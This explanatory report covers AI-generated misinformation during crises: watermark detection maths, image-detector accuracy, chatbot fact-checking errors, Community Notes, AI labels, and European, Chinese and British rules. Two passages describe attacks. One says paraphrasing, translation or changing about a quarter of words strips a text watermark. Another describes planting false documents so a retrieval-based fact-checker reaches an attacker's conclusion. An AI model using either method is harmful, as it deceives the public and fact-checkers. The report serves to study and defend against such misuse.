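Before the model picks each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the words on the list. If several words would do equally well, the model more often chooses a listed one. If only one word makes sense, its score is usually so high that the model picks it even if it isn't listed. The list changes with every word, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words.

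Anyone who has the secret rule can reconstruct the lists and count how many words of a text were on them. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text, g is the number that were on the favoured list, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that each list contains. An unmarked text should contain about γT listed tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from γT by luck. So z is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

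Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and 70% of the words in a marked text are on their lists.

- For 50 words, g = 35 and z = (35 − 25) / √12.5 ≈ 2.8.
- For 200 words, g = 140 and z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest raising an alert when z is above 4, which happens by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts. That threshold flags the 200-word text but not the 50-word one, although both contain the same share of listed words. With these numbers, z is 0.4√T, so a text needs more than 100 words to exceed 4. The human posts in CrisisFake average 15 words, and a watermarked text of that length would have a z of about 1.5. Even if the model used only listed words, the text would need at least 16 of them to reach 4.

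Pooling messages could help in some cases. If the man in Eastbrook posted forty marked messages of 15 words each, the combined 600 words would give a z of about 9.8. But an investigator would first have to work out that the forty posts belonged together, and would need to count each repeated phrase only once, since it gets the same result every time.

In a test on news-like passages of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts. The ones they missed were mostly predictable passages, including some the model had memorised. Crisis news also contains a lot of predictable text. A report must get the place, the death toll and the hospital's name right, so a watermark can't change them.

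A threshold of 4 should produce about 0.3 false alerts among the 9,900 human posts about Eastbrook's water, compared with 99 from the hypothetical style detector. Across 100 million human posts, however, the same threshold would produce about 3,000.

### Which texts carry a watermark now

Google and Anthropic use versions of a different method, SynthID-Text. At each step, it draws several candidate words from the model and enters them in a knockout tournament, where a secret key and the preceding words help decide the winners. The detector checks whether the text contains more of the words favoured by the key than chance would produce. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic marks all text from Claude models released since 2 August 2026, when European rules on marking AI content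 took effect. By 8 November, its list of marked models also included two older ones.

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT prompted the warnings of 2023, has been slower to mark text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it built a text watermark but had not released it by 2024, when it explained some of its reasons. Even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at OpenAI's scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on people who write in a second language and rely more on AI for help. OpenAI now says it is working on marks for text and other kinds of output.

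About 190 organisations had signed the European code of practice on marking AI-generated content by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code doesn't require companies to watermark texts of under 200 tokens. This is reasonable because watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, but it exempts nearly every social media post. The code is more likely to help with content farms, whose articles are long enough to carry a clear signal.

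Watermarking will not help with people who avoid watermarked models, since anyone running a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. People can also have another model rewrite watermarked text, and Nemecek and colleagues report that paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken the signal. Light editing weakens it much less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to change about a quarter of the words in a long text to remove their watermark.

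A watermark also can't show how much the AI contributed. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. The hostel worker's translated call for help could therefore test positive if it were long enough, but the rumour that the man typed himself would not.

Access to the detectors is also limited. Each company's detector finds only that company's mark, and Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer one to outsiders. Under the European code, fact-checkers and the media get free access, and companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try them one at a time. The law firm PLMJ notes that only specialists will have access to watermark checks on ordinary text, because these are less reliable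 than other checks. A worried resident of Eastbrook would therefore have to wait for a specialist to run one.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do so without the watermark key by having Claude models write out a long number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should bias the choice in a way that depends on the preceding digits. In September, the choices of Claude Fable 5.1, a watermarked model, shifted with the last digit, while those of two unwatermarked models did not. After Anthropic listed one of those two as watermarked, its choices shifted similarly. The other newly watermarked model showed no shift. The shifts suggest a watermark, but the planned test was inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and some numbers more often than others.

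Nemecek and colleagues argue that this lack of outside verification is the real failure. No company has published how often its detector is wrong on real text, so a newspaper that gets a positive result during a riot can't tell how much to trust it.

### Detectors for images miss more each year

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from their collection of misleading posts on X. Half were AI-generated and half were real pictures with misleading captions. Three systems were specialised detectors that look mainly for traces left by image generators, and three were general AI models that can interpret pictures.

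| System | Type | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41% | 25% |
| RINE | Specialised | 53% | 31% |
| BFree | Specialised | 53% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55% | 15% |

Chrysidis and colleagues found that all six detectors caught a smaller share of the AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023. RINE's detection rate fell from 75% to 39%, and even Gemma, which caught the most, fell from 82% to 62%. The rate of false alarms stayed about the same. Detection probably fell because image generators improved while the researchers used the same versions of the detectors throughout.

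Errors in the dataset's labels will have lowered the scores a little, and newer models may do better than these six. But the test includes only fakes that someone on X had spotted, and those nobody noticed may be harder to detect.

How often an alert is right also depends on how common AI-made images are. In the test, 79% of GPT-5-mini's alerts were right, but AI made only about 16% of the misleading images in the full collection. Among 1,000 images with that mix, GPT-5-mini would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 127, so 41% of its alerts would be right.

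All of the "real" images in this test were misleading, yet a perfect AI detector would have labelled every one of them "not AI". Miscaptioned pictures are much more common than AI-generated ones, so a person who takes "not AI" to mean "true" will be wrong very often.

General models and specialised detectors sometimes make different mistakes. The general models recognised that a clean-looking picture of the pope with a rainbow flag was AI-generated, probably because the scene was so unlikely, while all three specialised detectors missed it. The specialised detectors correctly judged a plausible scene showing Joe Biden that the general models got wrong. Using both might catch more fakes, though it could also add false alarms. Chrysidis and colleagues did not test videos, which became a much larger part of the problem in 2025.

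### Marks and records in image files

As with text, the company that generates an image can mark it. SynthID, Google's watermarking system, hides a signal in the pixels. A company can also attach a provenance record to the file, which is a digitally signed note of where the image came from. The usual standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and some camera makers use it too.

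Several of the largest AI companies now use watermarks, C2PA records or both. OpenAI uses both in its images and is extending them to audio. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* dates OpenAI's adoption of Google's watermark to May 2026. Meta attaches C2PA records, according to InfoQ (2026), and Anthropic adds them to supported image files that Claude produces.

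Using both a record and a watermark makes sense because they fail in different ways. The record can hold more detail, but it is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. The watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the record doesn't.

Detecting a mark could be very useful in an emergency. If the picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster had carried a mark that Network Rail could check, its controllers would have known within minutes that it wasn't an ordinary photograph. They might still have sent someone to look, since people also use AI to sharpen real photographs. If they had checked and found no mark, they would have learned almost nothing, because the picture could have come from a camera or from a generator that adds no marks, or a program could have removed the mark.

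Records from cameras could help with the opposite problem, the liar's dividend. If the neighbour in Eastbrook had used a camera that signs its files, the men at the hostel would find it harder to dismiss the video as AI-generated. But the record wouldn't prove that a caption was right, and most witnesses will film with whatever device they have with them.

None of these companies' announcements shows what share of the fakes in circulation carries a mark that still works. That share matters more than the number of companies taking part, because people who intend to deceive can choose tools that don't add marks.

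### Asking a chatbot what happened

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. Two mistakes by X's chatbot Grok show different ways this can fail. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok mistook footage from Sudan for a missile strike. The footage was real, so even a perfect test for AI content would have missed the error. Grok needed to establish where and when the footage was filmed. That September, Grok named the wrong person as Charlie Kirk's killer. The killer's identity wasn't yet public, so the only safe reply was that nobody knew.

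Two errors among a vast number of answers are not enough to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about breaking news. To measure that, auditors would have to ask the same questions repeatedly in the first hours of many crises and compare the answers with what later turned out to be true. A test on older news would be too easy, because the chatbot could find reliable reports that didn't exist in those first hours.

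Grok is also the AI system that writers of Community Notes mention most. Of their notes about images that named a particular system, 47% named Grok and 16% named ChatGPT. Some of these mentions identified the program that had made a picture, but many were links to a chatbot's analysis. In Chrysidis and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast missed nearly half of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real ones. The researchers showed it only the picture and asked for a one-word answer, so it may do better on X, where it can also look at the surrounding posts. Even so, a note that cites Grok's assessment of a picture as proof relies on weak evidence.

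Chatbots are no more reliable at judging text. In CrisisFake, a small Llama model flagged 13.3% of the AI posts and 19.2% of the human ones when Zhou and Zhan used its simplest yes-or-no rule. Most people now use much larger chatbots, but a larger model won't help if a 15-word post contains no clues.

People can also tamper with what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Wei and colleagues describe attacks in which an attacker plants false documents where a fact-checking system will look for evidence, so that the system reaches the conclusion the attacker wants.

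Zhou and Zhan recommend looking at other evidence instead of writing style: whether independent sources confirm the claim, what the account has posted before, whether the accounts are acting together, and whether the place and time fit. A chatbot can help gather some of this evidence, particularly if it links to a police statement or an earlier copy of a photograph that people can check themselves.

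The question people ask also matters. Suppose a woman in Eastbrook shows a chatbot the post about the poisoned reservoir and asks whether it is AI-generated. The chatbot replies that it looks human-written, which is correct, since the man typed it himself. She takes this as confirmation that the reservoir is poisoned and warns her neighbours. A correct answer would have been far more useful to her if she had asked who else had reported the poisoning and what the water company had found.

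## What have platforms done, and did it reduce the spread?

Corrections from other users are the best-supported measure. On X, people repost a misleading post about half as often once a correction appears under it, but by then it has usually had most of its reposts. Labels that identify AI content make people believe it less even when it is true, and platforms often fail to apply them. X has threatened to stop paying accounts that post unlabelled AI videos of wars, but didn't reply when reporters asked how many it had punished.

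### How X decides which notes to show

A Community Note doesn't need a majority. X's software uses each rater's past ratings to estimate a viewpoint, which in practice lines up closely with left and right in politics, as Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain. It then looks for the scores that best explain all the ratings. In simplified form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

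If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of its good ratings, so its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because slant can't explain those ratings. X shows the note once the score passes a threshold.

Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing raters judge two notes. All 80 on the left and four on the right find the first note helpful, for a total of 84. The second gets 56 helpful ratings from the left and 14 from the right, for a total of 70. The first would win a vote, but X's method favours the second because 70% of each side found it helpful.

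This makes it hard for one political camp to push its own notes through, but it keeps many accurate notes hidden, particularly on divisive subjects such as immigration. A note also needs about ten ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that 54% of the notes still awaiting agreement have fewer than ten. A correct, uncontroversial note about the silt in Eastbrook's water could therefore never appear because too few raters had seen the rumour.

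### Waiting for a note

Chrysidis and colleagues used CONVEX, the collection of notes on misleading pictures and videos, to measure how long posts went before someone proposed a note, and how many eventually had a note that raters agreed on.

| Type of post | Median wait for a first note | Posts with a note that raters agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 hours | 29.5% |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours | 36.2% |
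| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 hours | 28.4% |
| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours | 30.5% |

AI content took longer to receive a note, perhaps because people took longer to suspect it. Raters then agreed more often about the note, especially on videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI videos still contain visible mistakes and that note writers can cite a detection tool, which gives raters on both sides something to check. Those tools are often wrong, so a note can be wrong even when raters agree on it. Raters can also agree that a note is unhelpful, in which case X doesn't show the note.

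An 11-hour wait for a first note is long in a crisis. A false name for the Southport attacker was on X by 16:49, about 27 hours before the crowd attacked the mosque. A note written 11 hours after that would have come at about four in the morning, when people had already spent the evening reading and sharing the name, and it would still have needed ratings.

### Do notes reduce sharing?

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023. Users had proposed a note for each, and X eventually showed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that both had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace until the note appeared. They estimated the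 note's effect from the difference between the two over the next 48 hours.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because notes come late. On average, a post already had about 1,670 reposts when its note appeared, three quarters of the 2,234 it would have received without one. The note prevented 259 reposts, or 46.1% of the roughly 562 still to come.

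Views fell much less than reposts, but anyone who saw a post after the note appeared could also see the correction. Notes also shortened the chains of people reposting from one another, through which rumours often spread. The effect was larger on posts with pictures or videos, and on those where the note writer alleged that media had been altered. However, the data predate today's video generators.

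The comparison posts may have been less clearly false than the posts that received notes, because raters never agreed on the notes for them. To check their method, Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. They found no effect in that hour, as they should if the method works.

Only 17% of posts in the study got a visible note. If those posts were as popular as the rest, notes reduced reposts across the whole sample by only about 2% (17% of 11.6%). The posts with notes were probably more popular, which would make the true figure higher, but many misleading posts never attract a proposed note.

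Two findings about X's Community Notes seem to contradict each other. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) calls it curious that Yuwei Chuai's team found in one study that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and in a second that they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. The second study measured engagement after X had introduced notes across the platform, and the researchers thought notes probably appear too late to reduce it. Notes can therefore greatly reduce the spread of individual posts while the programme barely changes how much misinformation circulates overall.

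People who write misleading posts seem to lose little when they receive a note. Borenstein and colleagues cite a study in which users gained followers and likes afterward, and a 2025 paper is titled *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*. However, Chuai's team found that a note roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete the post.

### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes shown was 86% higher a year later. X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no human had proposed one. The researchers take this as a sign that AI extends coverage. That is probably right, although some people may not have written a note because the AI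 had already proposed one.

The Community Writer is fairly quick. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time. It finds posts through users who request a note or ask Grok whether something is true. In the largest list of such posts, a tenth were at most nine minutes old when they arrived, but half were more than three hours old. CONVEX ends in January 2026, so most of its waiting times come from before these programs became common.

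Information voids remain a problem because the Community Writer can decline to write a note if it can't find adequate sources. That is the right decision, but it may leave people without a note when they most want an answer. Miller and colleagues say human notes often do best on fast-moving topics.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It submitted 1,614 notes, and raters liked them better than human notes on the same posts, by about ten percentage points among political moderates. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later, because X gave the program posts only after enough users had flagged them, and late notes collect fewer ratings. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage over human ones.

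These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, and people can find an inaccurate note helpful. This matters because the Community Writer runs on versions of Grok. In *Meta Oversight Board* (2025), evidence submitted in a case about a fake war video, Stockwell reports that during the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, Grok misidentified AI videos of missile strikes as genuine in replies to users. The Community Writer has more safeguards than a chatbot's reply. For example, if a note describes a picture as old, another model checks that the cited source shows the same picture. But Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the notes were accurate, or whether the notes reduced sharing.

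### What labels do to belief

A label marking content as AI-made can appear as soon as someone posts it, without waiting for raters. But readers may take the label as a judgement on whether the content is true, when it only shows how the content was made.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. Labelling a headline false had three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. If a fire service used AI to translate an evacuation order and labelled it "AI-generated", some readers might therefore trust it less.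 A more exact label, such as "translated with AI and checked by our staff", might prevent this.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tried reduced belief in the claim, but labels that only mentioned AI barely changed whether people said they would engage with the post. So a label might help the person who reads it without slowing the spread much. The study asked people what they would do and didn't observe them on a real platform.

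Fakes without a label may also seem more credible when others are labelled. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the other false headlines as more accurate than when there were no warnings. These were fact-checkers' warnings, so the result may not carry over to AI labels. If it does, labelling only some fakes could undo part of the benefit. For example, a platform might label 30 of 100 fakes. If belief fell by ten percentage points for each of those and rose by two for each of the other 70, the rise would cancel nearly half of the benefit (140 points out of 300).

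Platforms label AI-generated content very inconsistently. In an October 2025 audit, the newsletter Indicator found the correct label on only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms with its provenance record intact, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automatically labels still images that carry a recognised mark, but for video and audio it relies on uploaders to declare that they used AI, which people who want to deceive others won't do.

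Another approach is to let people submit suspicious messages for checking. Stockwell recommends offering this inside messaging apps, as a chatbot on the Taiwanese service LINE does. The chatbot compares a message with existing fact-checks and can pass it on to a person. It handled more than 230,000 submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic. This approach can reach private messages that other users can't annotate, but the number of submissions doesn't show how many people changed their minds or stopped forwarding a message.

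### Withholding payment

On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, X changed the rules for its revenue-sharing programme. Creators in the programme who post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was made with AI lose payments for 90 days, and permanently after another offence. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes this as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI. The videos can stay up, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out.

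This addresses the financial motive for making fakes and leaves everyone free to post, but its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover still pictures, old footage with a false caption, or fake videos of riots or terrorist attacks. It also doesn't affect people who earn nothing from X.

X finds violations mainly through Community Notes and the data that AI tools leave in files, so the rule has the weaknesses of both. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026), from the newsletter Indicator, counted AI posts about the war in its first days. The eleven posts with a visible note had more than 36 million views. Another 38 proposed notes on AI posts lacked the ratings to appear, and those posts had 47 million views. If X ignores notes that it doesn't show, more than half of the views in this sample went to posts that could keep earning money.

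There is little evidence of enforcement. X didn't reply when reporters asked how many accounts it had stopped paying, according to Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026). About a week after the announcement, a researcher at ISD said that the feeds he monitored were still full of AI content about the war. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, personally asked one paid account to label a fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire. The account ignored the request, and the video stayed online and passed two million views. These examples show that the rule didn't stop the fakes, but they can't show whether it reduced them, because the war was also increasing demand.

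X has since changed its whole payment system. In March its owner, Elon Musk, paused a plan to base payments more on views from a creator's own region, which would have made posting about another country's politics from abroad less profitable. Indicator's *Briefing* reported in July that, according to X's own data, the highest-paid creators were bad for the platform. In August X announced that it would replace revenue sharing with rewards for original content, according to Pavithran's *New rules revealed*. This could discourage people from recycling old footage, the most common kind of visual misinformation. But an AI fake is original in the sense that nobody has posted it before, so the new programme could favour it unless X also enforces its disclosure rule in that programme.

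### Changing what feeds show

A platform can also show doubtful posts to fewer people. Facebook did this after the 2020 US election, when it temporarily changed its news feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that untrustworthy news sources' share of what users saw fell by about a quarter.

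That is a large drop for a change that didn't require anyone to check each post. The news was changing at the same time, though, so the change to the feed may not explain all of it, and the evidence concerns links to news sites rather than AI pictures. A feed that favours established sources might also bury useful posts, such as a resident's real video of a blocked road during a flood. Still, a platform can make the change within hours and reverse it once official information is available, which suits an information void better than a system that needs a source for every correction.

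Meta's emergency procedure, the Crisis Policy Protocol, was active for both Israel and Iran during their war in June 2025, but Meta's automated moderation systems kept using their existing models and thresholds. This emerged from a case before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

### One video from the Israel-Iran war

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war, a Facebook page posted a video of ruined buildings with text claiming that it was live from Haifa, in Israel. The page had 161,000 followers and presented itself as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. It had more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes what happened to it:

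1. That day, Meta's software flagged the post as possible misinformation and put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers. They had more posts than they could handle and never reached it.
2. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's software didn't give the reports enough priority for a person to look at them.
3. The news agency AFP had found that a very similar video from TikTok was AI-made. Meta copies such ratings only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the text on this video may have been enough to prevent a match.
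4. Nobody at Meta considered its strictest AI label, "High Risk AI", because only in-house policy staff can apply it and nobody had referred the post to them.
5. One of the users appealed to the Board, which took the case in November. Meta then reviewed the video for the first time, left it up and decided that it was too late for a label.
6. The Board asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for violations that included misrepresenting identity and artificially boosting engagement, which also removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from Meta.

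Several people and programs had detected the video by the end of the first day, and some commenters pointed out that it was AI-made. The main problem was that Meta had no way to use any of these signals to reach a decision during the 12-day war.

On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. It didn't think Meta should have removed the video for its content, because the video was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. But the label might not have slowed the video much, because Meta doesn't show labelled posts to fewer people, although it may warn people who try to share them. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts as well. A "false" rating from a fact-checker could have reduced the video's reach, but Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing its fact-checking programme in the United States with user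 notes.

The Board also made seven recommendations, and Meta replied on 8 May. The Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta refused to create separate rules for AI content. Meta said it already met the recommendation not to depend on outside partners to spot dangerous claims, and had partly carried out three others, including better detection. It was still considering whether it could use the "High Risk" labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI.

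Meta defended its existing approach by saying that it works with experts to list harmful claims before major events. Mansour objects that this covers only crises that Meta can predict. But many rumours are predictable even when the crises are not. After Southport and Liverpool, a platform could prepare for the claim that an attacker is an asylum seeker without knowing where the next attack will be.

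### The case against removal

The Board holds that the risk of people being misled doesn't by itself justify limits on free speech, even when the content is a fake war video. It applies a standard from international human rights law, under which a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting people's safety, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. Under this standard, a platform shouldn't delete a video if labeling it would be enough.

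Platforms also have practical reasons to be cautious about deleting posts. In an information void, moderators often can't know which claims will turn out to be true. The SARS rumours in Guangdong, for example, were partly right. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysts thought the video was probably AI-made. Stockwell says that the video showed a precise strike on the gates, while the real attack killed civilians. Deleting the video would have made the minister's claim harder to examine, whereas a label could have told viewers that it wasn't footage of the attack.

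Platforms make a similar case for themselves. Meta's *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* argues that labels and added context avoid unnecessary limits on speech. In its statement on the Haifa video, *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta says it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. X holds that its users, not the company or an AI, should decide which notes appear. These principles are reasonable, but they also suit companies that earn money from attention, because the posts stay up.

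The free-expression argument is much weaker against withholding payment, because nobody has a right to earn advertising money from a fake. It has some force against reducing a post's reach, especially if the platform doesn't tell the author. It is strong against removal in a case like the Haifa video, but less so when a false accusation could send a crowd to someone's door that night. Meta's rules would already allow it to remove the claim that hostel residents poisoned Eastbrook's reservoir, if it knew that people were gathering outside the hostel. In the Haifa case, Meta took the lack of a warning from a local partner as a sign that there was no such danger, but a town like Eastbrook may not have a partner to send one.

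## Do laws, official statements and corrections help?

Corrections usually make people believe a false claim less, and the effect sometimes lasts for weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, accurate messages from trusted sources also changed some people's behaviour. There is much less evidence about whether laws help. The European Union, China and Britain all have rules that could apply to AI-made rumours, but most are new. The only results recorded so far are fines, detentions and prosecutions, which don't show whether fewer people believed a rumour.

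| Measure | In force since | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, labelling duties | 2 August 2026 | AI companies and organisations that use AI |
| EU Digital Services Act, crisis mechanism | 17 February 2024, when the Act took full effect | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU |
| China, labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users |
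| China, penalties for rumours | 1 January 2026 (current version) | Everyone |
| UK, false communications offence | 31 January 2024 | People who send messages |
| UK, Ofcom's crisis measures | Laid before Parliament on 18 June 2026 | Larger or riskier social platforms |

### Europe's labels and emergency power

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Organisations that use AI must also tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, and when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties are four months old, so it is too early to judge how well authorities enforce them.

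Two exemptions from the labelling duties matter in a crisis. A publisher doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This is sensible for a newspaper, but a content farm could claim the same exemption after checking only the headline. The duties also don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so the man in Eastbrook could post his forty messages about the reservoir without labelling them.

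The Digital Services Act covers what platforms spread, whether a person or an AI made it. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include lawful misinformation. In a crisis, the European Commission can also require them to examine whether they are making a serious threat worse and, if so, to act. The Act defines a crisis as "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or public health, so the definition covers epidemics as well as attacks. The Commission can use this power only if a board of national regulators recommends it. Its measures last up to three months at first, and the platforms choose how to comply.

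Those limits partly address an objection from European Digital Rights and other campaign groups, who warned in 2022 that an earlier draft would let the Commission declare an emergency by itself. The limits also make the mechanism slower, so it suits a war or an epidemic better than a riot. The crowd in Southport attacked the mosque little more than a day after the false name appeared, and a board of regulators from 27 countries could easily take longer than that to agree.

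The Commission has instead acted mainly through its ordinary powers. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against X, partly over content about the Hamas attack on Israel two months earlier. Two years later it fined X €120 million, but for other violations. One was selling blue verification marks in a way that misled users about who was behind an account. With one of these marks, an account called Bloomberg Feed could look official when it shared the fake picture of the Pentagon. The fine didn't settle the part of the case about false and illegal content.

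### China labels content and detains people

China's labelling rules go further than Europe's. AI services must add a visible label to text, pictures, audio and video, and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, probable or suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may remove or forge a label. A service can still provide output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record of the user's identity.

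The police can also detain people for five to ten days, without a trial, for deliberately disturbing public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting a disaster or epidemic. Under criminal law, a person who invents such a report and spreads it online can go to prison for up to three years, or seven if the consequences are serious. In an early case, in 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write a false story that a train crash had killed nine people. More than 15,000 people had clicked on it. The case of the man who made a riverside park in Pengshan look flooded was later and milder.

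Chinese authorities publish many such cases, which shows that they enforce the rules but not how many people the publicity deterred from posting fakes. Similarly, China's internet regulator reported removing more than 960,000 items in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, but gave no estimate of what the campaign prevented.

The main danger of punishing rumours is that people with useful warnings, such as doctors, may keep quiet. When reliable information is scarce, the police often know no more than the person they are punishing. At the end of December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS. The police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. Li had the name wrong, but the illness was caused by a new coronavirus, and he later died of it. In January 2020 China's Supreme People's Court commented that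 the public might have been better off believing the "rumour", because people might have started wearing masks and avoiding crowds.

### Britain's crime of lying

British law also punishes individuals, but prosecutors have to prove much more. Under section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, people commit an offence if they send information they know is false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and have no reasonable excuse. The offence came into force on 31 January 2024 (Crown Prosecution Service, *Communications Offences*), six months before the Southport riots began. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that prosecutors had chosen some people accused of spreading disinformation about the Southport attack as test cases.

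The results were modest. By early 2025 prosecutors had charged 292 people under the Act's new communications offences, but only 23 of them with sending a false communication. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that opposes the offence, reported these figures based on data prosecutors gave The Telegraph. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee notes that police arrested one X user over false information about the Southport attacker, but prosecutors didn't have enough evidence to charge the user.

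The offence requires a person to know that what they are sending is false. Someone who repeats a false name because they believe it has therefore not committed it, even if a crowd then attacks a mosque. AI makes this knowledge harder to prove, since a person who posted a chatbot's wrong answer can say they trusted it. The requirement protects people like Li Wenliang, but it also means the offence doesn't cover most people who spread a rumour.

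Critics also find the offence unclear. The committee called it vaguely worded, and X asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, for clear examples. Ofcom refused because it thought examples would lead platforms to apply the offence too crudely, but it admitted that such messages wouldn't be easy for companies to identify. An article in the Statute Law Review, *Online Safety Act 2023 and the sending of threatening or false communications* (2025), concludes that the offence keeps many of the problems of the laws it replaced.

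### Ofcom's crisis measures

Most of the Online Safety Act concerns platforms. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) adds measures for emergencies to the codes that platforms can follow to comply with the Act. A platform should write a plan that lists the warning signs to watch for, name a crisis team with enough senior people to make quick decisions, and carry out the plan as soon as reasonably practicable. Large platforms should also open a direct line for the police. After the crisis, or after 90 days if it is ongoing, the platform should record its key decisions and review how well the plan worked.

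A written crisis plan could help platforms respond faster. Meta told the committee that it activated its crisis protocol for the 2024 riots on 5 August, a week after the murders. But Ofcom leaves each platform to decide when a crisis has begun and what counts as a significant increase in harmful content. The think tank Demos wanted platforms to respond within eight hours, citing research that harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis.

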